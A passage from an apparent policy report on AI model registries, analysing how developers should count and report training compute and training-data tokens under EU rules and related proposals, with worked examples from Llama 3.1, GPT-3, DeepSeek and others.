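Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens the formula misses about 4 percent, and with 131,072 tokens it misses about 67 percent. The Commission's footnote compares one-twelfth of the context with the number of parameters instead of the width, which is almost certainly a mistake, since any model with a billion parameters would pass that test at every context length now in use. A registry should correct this because developers increasingly train on long documents and chains of reasoning.

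The Commission offers the formula 6 × P × D only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues set P to the number of active parameters instead. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them puts it at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

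The hardware method shows that the smaller figure is right. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Even running at full 8-bit speed without a pause, the chips could have completed only 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the larger figure is impossible.

### A worked comparison

Llama 3.1 405B suits a full comparison because Meta published all the inputs to both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and utilisation between 38 and 43 percent.

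| Method | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, simple | 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Architecture, with attention | Simple figure plus about 7 percent | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware, 40 percent utilisation | 3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The 7 percent follows from the formula for long contexts. About 5 percent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, for which the formula gives 67 percent. The rest used texts of about 8,000 tokens, for which it gives 4 percent, so the weighted average is roughly 7 percent. Erben and colleagues' detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, which agrees.

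The hardware estimate is 16 percent above the simple architecture estimate. Idle time probably explains part of the gap. Meta's utilisation figures describe the chips while training was running, whereas the hours may include interruptions. Meta reported that the cluster was training effectively for a little over 90 percent of one 54-day stretch. If that rate held throughout training, the hardware estimate would fall to about 4.0 × 10^25.

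Llama is a fairly good case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which would be about 18 percent from each figure at the average gap. A large discrepancy would prompt a closer look.

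This check is weaker than it seems, because the two methods are not fully independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the architecture needs per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. When a developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out, leaving tokens times operations per token. The hardware method does add the number of chips and the hours they ran, which a cloud company could confirm without seeing the model.

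### Hard cases

A developer can use either formula to calculate how much compute an activity used. The Commission's rules for cumulative compute determine whether that activity counts.

| Case | Does the compute count? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded synthetic data | Yes, if the data is not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100 | The developer needed all 100 to get the 10 |
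| Public synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Merged models | Yes, including the compute that trained the weights being combined | None beyond the general rule on capabilities |
| Distillation from a larger model | The larger model's training does not; running it to make private training data does | None given for leaving out the training |
| Reward models | Their training does not | None given |
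| Failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Reinforcement learning | Parameter updates do; there is no separate rule for the rest | The general rule on capabilities |

**Synthetic data.** The exclusion for public data makes sense for a developer that downloads a dataset and cannot tell which parts a model wrote, but less so for the company that generated the data and knows exactly how much compute it used. As worded, the exclusion would let that company remove this compute from its total by publishing the dataset. Few companies would give valuable data to competitors just to lower their total, but one close to a threshold might consider it.

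**Merged models.** Developers can combine the weights of several trained models into one, or use existing models as parts of a larger sparse model. If a developer builds a sparse model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the total under the Commission's rule is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models tends to pool abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by adding many slightly smaller models to a large one. The Commission's sum is safer for a registry, provided that a base model shared by several components is counted only once.

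**Distillation.** Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and a student model with 20 billion parameters trains on them once. Generating the tokens takes only forward passes, so it uses 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student uses 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the teacher therefore accounts for almost 90 percent of the student's cumulative compute. This figure excludes the teacher's own training, which might have taken 10^26 FLOP.

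There are practical reasons to leave a teacher model's training compute out of a student model's total. A developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher, and adding the full amount to every student's total would make small models look like frontier ones. But leaving it out hides the main reason such a student is capable. A registry could address this by asking for the teacher's name or registration number, which takes one line and no arithmetic.

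When a model is trained on human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the main model's answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model but does not mention the compute used to run it, so the general rule seems to include the latter. Erben and colleagues also count only the compute used to run a reward model whose parameters stay fixed. The amounts have often been trivial. For a related method that compares good and bad answers, they estimate about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the Tülu 405B model, against roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the original model's training. A reward model that reasons at length about each answer could use far more compute.

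A developer might abandon a large training run halfway and start again with better settings. If it keeps none of the weights, the Commission leaves out the abandoned run's compute, because only what the engineers learned carries over. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the model, the compute used up to that copy counts, because it shaped the final model. A registry entry therefore records the compute that went into one model, which can be much less than the company used to develop it.

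**Reinforcement learning** is now the most important gap in measuring training compute. Generating an attempt at a task takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and updating the model on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation adds a third to the compute used for updates. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every 6 used for updates, so a developer that counted only updates would report less than a quarter of the total.

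The imbalance can be far larger, as with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, which learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move, over 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP it used to train on that move.

Under the Commission's general rule, the attempts would probably count, since they contribute to capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues also count them, but by a different test: they include any computation whose outputs depend on the current state of the model in training, because those outputs are hard to reuse for another model. A registry should state explicitly whether it counts the attempts. In early 2025, Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, which they said they would probably not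 have predicted a year earlier.

### Should the cost of making data count?

Counting synthetic data is the most disputed part of the rule. Erben and colleagues advise against it. Their advice is a reasonable guide to developers' views because they built on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and spoke informally with company employees.

A model's training compute should include the compute used to generate its synthetic training data. Those who would exclude it argue that a developer can store the data, sell it and train many models on it, so the compute belongs to the data and not to one model. But a developer can also turn a pretrained base model into a dozen products, and the base model's compute counts towards all of them. The field is meant to show what went into each model, so counting the same compute in several entries would mislead only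 someone who added up the entries to get a company's total compute.

They also object that developers discard different numbers of samples. One may keep the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred, so the same finished example can represent very different amounts of compute. That is true, but it supports the Commission's rule. Selection is part of what makes the data good, and the developer that generated a hundred answers used more compute to get its example. Developers can log chip use while they generate the data, so they don't have to reconstruct the amount of compute from the finished dataset.

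The objection is much stronger when a developer buys text generated by another company's model. The developer usually does not know how many active parameters that model has or which chips it ran on, so it cannot estimate the compute used to generate the text to within 30 percent, and perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. An auditor would have trouble too, since a dataset does not show which model wrote it. Erben and colleagues also worry about unequal treatment of companies that generate data and companies that buy it.

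These problems are a good reason to record the compute for data generation on a separate line, but not to omit it. In the distillation example, omitting it would cut the student's recorded compute by nine-tenths. The Commission had little choice but to include it, since recital 111 names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. A registry written from scratch could ask developers for measured compute if they ran the generating model themselves, and for the number of tokens and the model's name if they bought the data.

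### Ten percent or thirty

The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues would require the reported figure to fall within 10 percent of an independent assessment. The Commission accepts any method, provided that the estimate is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the correct figure may lie between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the Commission relies first on the provider's honest judgement rather than on an outside assessment.

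The Commission chose the looser margin because providers may struggle to estimate compute precisely, for example before training is complete. Under the guidelines, they should estimate their compute before the large pretraining run begins. At that stage, utilisation and the length of the run are forecasts, and the provider may not have planned its post-training in detail. The 2024 proposal requires an entry only before public deployment, when these quantities are known. The EU also uses the number mainly to determine whether a model crosses a threshold, so a 30 percent error matters only for models near it.

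Timing explains only part of the difference. Meta's figures describe a finished model, yet a developer that reported the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 would be 14 percent below an assessor who used the hardware method, and would fail the 10 percent test without having done anything wrong. If two estimates differed by the average factor of 1.4, a developer that reported the lower one would fall outside even the Commission's margin if the higher one were correct.

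A 10 percent tolerance works only if the registry prescribes the method. For pretraining, the registry could require developers to calculate compute as 6 times active parameters times tokens, with the correction for attention. Developers know all of these quantities, so 10 percent would then be generous. A tolerance of 30 percent is more realistic for data generation and reinforcement learning, which involve more varied work, often on chips that are also running other jobs.

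Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track minor techniques in detail if together they use less than 20 percent of the total. That would save work, but it would use up two-thirds of the Commission's margin, leaving only a third for measurement error. An exemption of a few percent would still cover most trivial items.

### Easy to log, hard to define

Training compute is the easiest of the three fields to log. Chips are expensive, so any large developer already tracks how many it uses, for how long and how efficiently. With 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, which makes complete logs unwieldy, but Erben and colleagues suggest regulators could accept averages and totals. They recommend the hardware method for most regulatory purposes, partly because it reveals less about a model's design than parameter and token counts do.

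Measuring compute from chip usage works best with a simple counting rule, because it captures everything the chips did and cannot separate two jobs that share a chip. For each exclusion in the rule, whether for evaluations, reward models or public data, the developer must work out which operations belong to which activity. A rule that counted only parameter updates would be simpler to apply, but it would miss much of the compute used to produce distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning.

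A registry can avoid some of this trade-off by recording the components of training compute as well as the total. Three entries would be enough: parameter updates in pretraining, parameter updates in post-training, and the running of models to produce training data or attempts at tasks. The developer would state its method for each. Officials could then approximate either the narrow figure or the cumulative European one, and see compute moving from one stage to another. The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does. If it changes, officials could recalculate old totals from the separate entries, which would keep them comparable with new ones. They could not do this if the registry held only totals.

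## Counting tokens: what a dataset's size means

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report the size of their training data in tokens, to within 5 percent, but they don't define which tokens to count. A developer could truthfully give any of several numbers, and for one of the European Commission's example models, two of these differ by a factor of 164. The amount of data in a token also varies, because each developer chooses the program that splits its data into tokens.

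### Collected, unique and processed

Tokens collected are all the tokens a developer downloads, buys or generates, before removing anything. Unique tokens are those left after the developer removes poor and duplicate material, each counted once. Tokens processed are all the tokens the model is trained on, counted again each time they are repeated. In post-training the model also generates text, so a developer can count the tokens generated and the smaller number used for training.

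McKernon and colleagues confuse two of these quantities in their example. They write that GPT-3 "was trained with 499 billion tokens", but that is the combined size of the five datasets in OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 44 percent of the filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The text used at least once comes to about 240 billion tokens. OpenAI had collected far more text before filtering, which cut the Common Crawl portion from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

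Confusing the two token counts matters when an official uses one to estimate training compute. Multiplying 6 by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and the 300 billion tokens it was trained on gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the 499 billion tokens in its dataset instead gives 5.24 × 10^23 FLOP, which is two-thirds too high.

The opposite error can be much larger. The European Commission's guidelines include a "Model G" with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Its training compute was just over 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. Calculating compute from only the 61 billion unique tokens would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

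Most developers now repeat their better sources and leave some of the rest unused. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives unusually complete token counts for a model trained this way, Soofi S. The developers had about 16.35 trillion tokens for the main phase of training. Repeating selected sources brought the planned total to 23.05 trillion, of which the model processed about 20 trillion.

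| Model | Unique tokens available | Tokens processed | Processed per unique token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 499 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 |
| Model G | 61 billion | about 10 trillion | 164 |
| Soofi S, main phase | about 16.35 trillion | about 20 trillion | 1.2 |

A registry needs columns for both tokens processed and unique tokens. Tokens processed determine the training compute, while unique tokens measure how much different material the model learned from. The distinction matters because a model learns less from its hundredth reading of a text than from its first. The unique count should include only material the model read at least once, which is 240 billion tokens for GPT-3. Tokens collected are of little use, since discarded data has no direct effect on the model, although a copyright or privacy regulator might care about what a company copied.

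Developers can report tokens processed more accurately than unique tokens. Training proceeds in steps, and the developer knows how many tokens each step uses. The last phase of pretraining for Soofi S took 2,000 steps of about 50.3 million tokens each, or 100.66 billion in all. But its developers took the sizes of most source datasets from the publishers, who had calculated them with various tokenizers, so the developers describe those totals as approximate.

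Outsiders can rarely convert between the size of a dataset and the total number of examples processed in training, which includes repeats. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) uses Epoch AI's figures for dataset size, which count each example once. To estimate compute, Epoch AI multiplies the number of examples by the number of passes through them, but its database records the number of passes for only 22 percent of its 3,731 models.

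### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, each with an identifying number. Many developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters or bytes, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merge it into a new fragment, and add that fragment to the vocabulary. They repeat this until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. The tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

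Suppose one tokenizer has learned to join "a" and "n", and then "b" and "an". It cuts "banana bandana" into eight tokens: "ban", "an", "a", a space, "ban", "d", "an" and "a". Another has learned to join "n" and "a", and then "na" and "na". It cuts the same text into ten tokens: "b", "a", "nana", a space, "b", "a", "n", "d", "a" and "na".

Real vocabularies are much larger. The ten tokenizers in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) were released between 2018 and 2024 and have vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary has room for longer fragments, so the same text usually splits into fewer of them.

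In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) measured the differences on eight kinds of text, including essays, Python code and financial tables. They took 50 samples of each kind, each at least 1,000 characters long, and calculated the average number of characters per token for ten tokenizers. On emojis and strings of digits, the most efficient tokenizer averaged twice as many characters per token as the least efficient. For the other kinds, the gap was roughly 20 to 50 percent, several times the 5 percent tolerance.

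Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, found a wider gap on ordinary English. He ran 1,997 sentences of English news through the tokenizers of seven current model families. Six split the text into between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens, but Anthropic's newest tokenizer produced 84,000. (That tokenizer isn't public, so Serval used Anthropic's counting service, which the company describes as an estimate.) Two developers with the same English dataset could therefore correctly report different sizes, one 10 trillion tokens and the other 16 trillion.

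The differences are greater in languages that a tokenizer's designers gave less room. This table shows how many tokens Serval's translations needed for each token of the English original:

| Language | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
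| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The difference in token counts between languages depends largely on the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary. Serval trained several tokenizers that differed only in their share of French text. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when that text included no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French.

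Token counts can also change between models even when the data stays the same. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares matching sentences in English and Indian languages. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. If OpenAI had kept the same Hindi data, its token count would have fallen by roughly two-thirds. Willison notes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that when Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, it said the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. An official tracking one company over time could mistake either change for a change in the amount of data.

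Converting tokens to words doesn't help much. A common rule of thumb is that a token is about three-quarters of a word. Roberts and colleagues found that, for common English vocabulary, this underestimates the number of words per token for Claude and Gemini and overestimates it for DeepSeek and Mistral. For words drawn at random from a dictionary database, the average was only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token.

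### Models that read bytes

Some models don't use a learned vocabulary. ByT5 reads raw bytes and CANINE reads individual characters. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), this approach removes the disparity between languages but makes sequences longer. Reading bytes only partly removes the disparity, because a Hindi text still has more bytes than an English one with the same number of characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi letter three.

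If an ordinary tokenizer averages four bytes per token, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens becomes 40 trillion tokens for a byte-level model. The larger number is correct for calculating compute if the main network processes every byte separately. Some newer designs first group bytes into patches, and then the number of patches matters more. An official comparing datasets would need to know that the two counts represent the same amount of text.

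### Images, audio and video

An image's token count depends on the size of its patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 tokens with patches 16 pixels wide, and 1,024 tokens with patches 32 pixels wide. For sound, an encoder converts short slices of a recording into tokens. An hour of audio comes to 180,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, but an encoder that uses eight tokens for each of 75 slices a second would produce 2.16 million.

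With video, the developer also decides how many frames to keep. If each frame takes 256 tokens, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens at one frame a second and 22 million at 24 frames a second.

A total that combines such tokens with text tokens is hard to interpret. If a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text and a billion images of the size above, the total is about 11 trillion tokens with the larger patches and 14 trillion with the smaller ones, even though the data is identical. An official could not tell from a total of 14 trillion whether the model had learned mostly from books or mostly from video. Tokens can also represent nucleotides or amino acids, which a later section covers.

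The mixed total is still the right number for one purpose. A model's main network does about the same arithmetic for every token, whatever the token represents, so an official who wants to check the compute figure needs all of them. (A separate image or audio encoder adds some compute of its own.)

Other models have no natural token count. The Commission's Model B is a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise from them. The Commission estimated its compute from 200,000 chip-hours, without using a data count. The number of images better describes the dataset for a model like this. Epoch AI similarly counts images for vision models and timesteps for game-playing systems. Our World in Data warns that readers can compare systems directly only within one domain.

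### Synthetic data

Synthetic data makes it harder to decide what counts as unique. A developer might have a model rewrite a web page as an encyclopedia entry, a dialogue and a list of questions and answers. If the original and each new version have 1,000 tokens, the developer has 4,000 tokens of different wording but no more facts than the original page contained. Software that removes duplicates would probably keep all four texts, because it looks for similar wording. The data for Soofi S includes rephrased web pages and German machine translations of English documents, and its developers counted them all.

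Counting every version of a text is the only workable rule, because there is no standard way to measure how much new information each one contains. But a registry should also record how many of the tokens are synthetic. Otherwise a developer could make its dataset look ten times larger without finding any new sources, and officials couldn't tell.

Synthetic data also weakens the link between tokens and compute. The Commission's rule counts the compute used for discarded samples, but those samples don't belong in a count of training tokens. An official who recalculated the compute from the token count would get a lower figure than the developer reported, even if both entries were correct.

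### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the dataset can be tiny compared with the text the model produces. Suppose a developer has a million tasks, each described in 200 tokens, and the model makes 64 attempts at each one. The descriptions total 200 million tokens. If an attempt averages 20,000 tokens, the model generates 1.28 trillion tokens, and training on a tenth of the attempts would use 128 billion of them. A developer that reported only the size of its dataset would leave out both the tokens the model generated and the number used for training.

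Agents' attempts also contain text the model did not write, such as web pages and error messages from its tools. Developers usually don't train the model to predict this text, but the model still processes it. The simplest rule is to count every token in an attempt and to report separately the number of tokens in attempts used for training.

Post-training tokens can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and processed 33 trillion tokens in pretraining. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 percent below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Post-training that used just over 3 percent as much compute as pretraining would put the model over the threshold, and a registry that recorded only pretraining tokens would not show this.

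According to NVIDIA's page on V4-Pro, DeepSeek's post-training first produced separate expert models for particular fields, then combined their skills in one model through distillation. The tokens used to train the experts don't belong in the final model's count, for the same reason that a teacher model's training compute isn't counted as part of its student's. The entry should still mention the expert models.

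The boundary between stages isn't always clear. The main pretraining phase of Soofi S, for instance, included about 1.57 trillion tokens of examples in the format developers use for fine-tuning. A registry could let developers use their own stages, as long as they report the token count for each. Reporting these counts isn't much work even for a very small developer. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) breaks down the training of his Metis-1.6 models into 804.76 billion tokens of pretraining, 18 billion to extend the context and 200 billion of fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the pretraining figure would miss about a fifth of the total.

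### The present scale

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish most of the available token counts. The counts depend only loosely on model size. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) reports about 10.6 trillion for a model with 12 billion.

| Model | Date of report | Tokens | What the figure covers |
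|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | Pretraining |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | about 10.6 trillion | Pretraining, in three phases |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | Pretraining |
| Soofi S | July 2026 | about 26.7 trillion | Tokens processed in three phases of pretraining |
| Metis-1.6 | October 2026 | 1.02 trillion | Pretraining, context extension and fine-tuning |

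DeepSeek's figure is 110 times the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed in 2020. Small models can be trained on even more tokens. The Commission's Model C has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

Voluntary disclosure is uneven even for a single model. DeepSeek's technical report gives 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and more than 32 trillion for the dataset behind it. NVIDIA's page lists the training data as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", which is true, but 10 trillion is less than a third of either DeepSeek figure. DeepSeek (2026) published a separate technical document on V4 that describes the data in general terms and doesn't give its size.

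### Choosing a unit

A registry could let each developer count tokens with its own tokenizer, require one reference tokenizer, or ask for either the size in bytes or a separate count for each modality in its natural units.

| Unit | Comparability | Effort | What it shows a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, by the developer's own tokenizer | Poor, even for identical English text | Almost none | Training compute, when combined with active parameters |
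| Tokens, by a reference tokenizer | Good for text, but uneven across languages | Moderate; the developer must recut at least a sample | Relative size of text datasets |
| Bytes of text | Good, if the registry fixes the encoding and excludes compression; uneven across scripts | Small | Amount of text |
| Images, hours of audio, hours of video | Good within a modality | Small for a well-catalogued dataset | Which kinds of material the model learned from, and how much |

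A reference tokenizer would let the registry keep tokens, the familiar unit. Roberts and colleagues use a similar method to compare how much text different models can read at once. They convert each model's limit into characters, and then into the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer would need for an essay of that length. They call the choice of Llama 3 arbitrary, and a government would have to defend a similar choice for years. If it had picked GPT-4's tokenizer in 2023, its registry would still count nearly five times as many tokens for a Hindi sentence as for the same sentence in English.

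Bytes are a more lasting measure than tokens because they don't depend on any company's tokenizer, but the registry has to define how to count them. OpenAI equated GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of filtered Common Crawl text with about 400 billion tokens, or 1.4 bytes per token. Plain English text has about four bytes per token, so the 570 gigabytes must be a compressed size. The same ambiguity could affect newer figures. The datasets that *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists in terabytes total about 21.6 terabytes. That would be roughly 5.4 trillion tokens if the files are plain text, but 15 trillion if they are as tightly compressed as GPT-3's. A registry should therefore ask for the size of the uncompressed text in UTF-8.

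Natural units, such as hours of audio or number of images, work best for everything other than text. An official can understand 100,000 hours of recorded speech without knowing how the model's audio encoder works, and the figure stays the same when the developer changes the encoder. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses a similar criterion. To earn the point for data size, a developer must report the size in suitable units and break it down by modality, for example as 4 trillion tokens and 200 thousand images.

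None of these units is enough on its own, but a registry can combine two of them with little extra work. Developers should report how much unique data they used, in bytes for text and in images or hours for other modalities, and say what share is synthetic. They should also report the tokens processed at each stage, counted with their own tokenizer, because they already have that number and officials need it to check the compute.

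If a government will accept only one figure, it should be the amount of unique data. Officials can already use the compute and active parameters to estimate the number of tokens processed, at least for a simple training run, but those entries don't show how often the developer repeated its data. Assuming four bytes per token, Model G's entry would show about 250 gigabytes of unique text, but an official who saw only its compute and parameters might think the dataset held 40 terabytes.

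## What accuracy within 5 percent requires and how entries could be checked

Model G's developer could truthfully report either 61 billion or 10 trillion tokens, so the registry must define the correct figure before a tolerance is meaningful. McKernon and colleagues would require token counts to be within 5 percent of "the correct value" but don't explain how to establish it.

An accuracy requirement also needs to specify what the percentage is a share of. McKernon and colleagues measure the gap as a share of the correct figure, whereas the European Commission's 30 percent margin for compute is a share of the reported figure. The choice makes little difference at 5 percent but can matter at 30 percent. If the correct figure is 10 and a developer reports 14, the error is 40 percent of the correct figure but only 29 percent of the reported one, so the entry would be within a 30 percent margin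 by the Commission's method but not by McKernon and colleagues'.

### Measurement error and differences of definition

A developer with training logs can count the tokens it processed almost exactly. For *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, in 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. They round the total of 8,847,360,000 tokens to 8.8 billion, an error of 0.5 percent.

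Bookkeeping mistakes can be larger. Choi and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps. If the run had crashed just before a save, they would have had to repeat nearly 1,000 steps, and a log that counted those steps twice would have overstated the total by up to 5.6 percent. In a longer run with hundreds of saves, the same mistake would add less than one percent.

Honest developers can differ by much more than this when they count different things.

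| Reason for the difference | Gap between the two figures |
|---|---|
| Rounding the GPT-2 run to 8.8 billion tokens | 0.5 percent |
| Counting the steps lost in one crash of that run | Up to 5.6 percent |
| Unique tokens or tokens processed, Soofi S main phase | 22 percent |
| Choice of tokenizer, English news | Up to about 60 percent |
| Dataset size or tokens processed, GPT-3 | 66 percent |
| Unique tokens or tokens processed, Model G | A factor of 164 |

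A 5 percent tolerance can allow for rounding and bookkeeping errors, but only a clear definition of each reported quantity can remove the other differences. Without such definitions, the registry could penalise a developer for its choice of tokenizer.

### What rounding does to a figure

For token counts, the EU sets a minimum precision instead of a tolerance. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has a field for the number of "data points" in the training, testing and validation data. Developers must define the unit, such as tokens, images or hours of video. They give the number to at least two significant figures for the Commission's AI Office and at least one for national authorities.

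Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most about 5 percent. The error can be largest just above a power of ten. Rounding 10.5 trillion to 11 trillion adds 4.8 percent, while rounding 98.5 trillion to 99 trillion adds only 0.5 percent. Rounding 15 trillion to one significant figure gives 20 trillion, which is 33 percent too high.

Reporting a number to two significant figures doesn't make it accurate to within 5 percent. A developer could enter 1.5 × 10^13 tokens when the correct number was 3 × 10^13, and the entry would still have the two figures the form requires. The form also requires two figures for compute, where the Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent. A reported 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean anything from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25, so the AI Office learns very little from the second digit. A registry with a 5 percent tolerance should require three figures,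 because rounding to two could by itself cause an error of nearly 5 percent.

National authorities receive only the order of magnitude of the compute, and the form doesn't specify how to round it. If developers round down, 9.9 × 10^24 becomes 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 becomes 10^25. The authority can tell which side of the EU's 10^25 threshold each model is on, although the first figure is too low by a factor of almost ten. If developers round to the nearest power of ten, both figures become 10^25, and the authority can't tell which model is below the threshold.

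Outsiders' estimates have much larger errors. Epoch AI grades the figures in its database, with a 90 percent confidence interval of within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". Figures that a developer reports directly also get the top grade, although Epoch AI considers them much more accurate than a factor of 3. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI knew only that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip working for about 2,500 days. It assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Utilisation of 50 percent, also within Epoch AI's typical range, would have given 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4's figure is graded "Speculative" because it depends on secondhand reports. For a model like that, a registry entry accurate to within a factor of two would be a large improvement.

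### Checking one entry against the others

For a simple pretraining run, an official can estimate the tokens processed by dividing the compute by 6 times the number of active parameters. If the compute and parameter entries can each be wrong by up to 10 percent, the estimate can be up to 18 percent too low (0.9/1.1) when compute is understated and parameters are overstated, or up to 22 percent too high (1.1/0.9) when the errors are reversed. For a correct count of 10 trillion tokens, the estimate could therefore be anywhere from 8.2 trillion to 12.2 trillion.

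The reported token count may also be wrong by 5 percent, so the estimate can be 22 percent below the reported count or 29 percent above it even if every entry is within its tolerance. The gap could be wider for sparse models, because the 2024 proposal sets no tolerance for active parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware-based estimate of compute implies 16 percent more tokens than Meta reported.

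The check exposes gross errors, such as confusing the size of GPT-3's dataset with the number of tokens processed. But a dishonest developer could make false entries agree by reporting 8.2 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, understating the compute by 10 percent and overstating the parameters by 10 percent. Only the token count would fall outside its tolerance. The check also can't test the number of unique tokens, because the formula doesn't include it.

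The EU form also includes the number of days each type of chip ran, so an official can compare the reported compute with what the chips could have done. The form's examples are 4 × 10^5 A100 days, 2 × 10^5 H100 days and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. These are separate examples and don't describe a real model, but if one developer entered all three, an official would have good reason to ask about them. At their peak 16-bit speeds, the chips could have completed 2.8 × 10^25 operations, so the reported compute would imply 86 percent utilisation, far above the usual 20 to 60 percent. Developers need give chip-days to only one significant figure, so the true numbers could be as high as about 450,000 and 250,000, but utilisation would still be 72 percent. One innocent explanation is that the H100s ran at 8 bits, which would bring utilisation down to 53 percent, within the usual range.

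### Logs, audits and outside records

The training log is the best evidence of how many tokens were processed, but the developer writes it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a set of claims about each training run, including dataset identifiers, start and end times and a checksum of the logs. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The signature ties the claims to one exact model file. After signing, the developer can't edit the log unnoticed or reuse it for another model. The developer can still sign a false log, but an investigator would then have a specific false statement and know who signed it.

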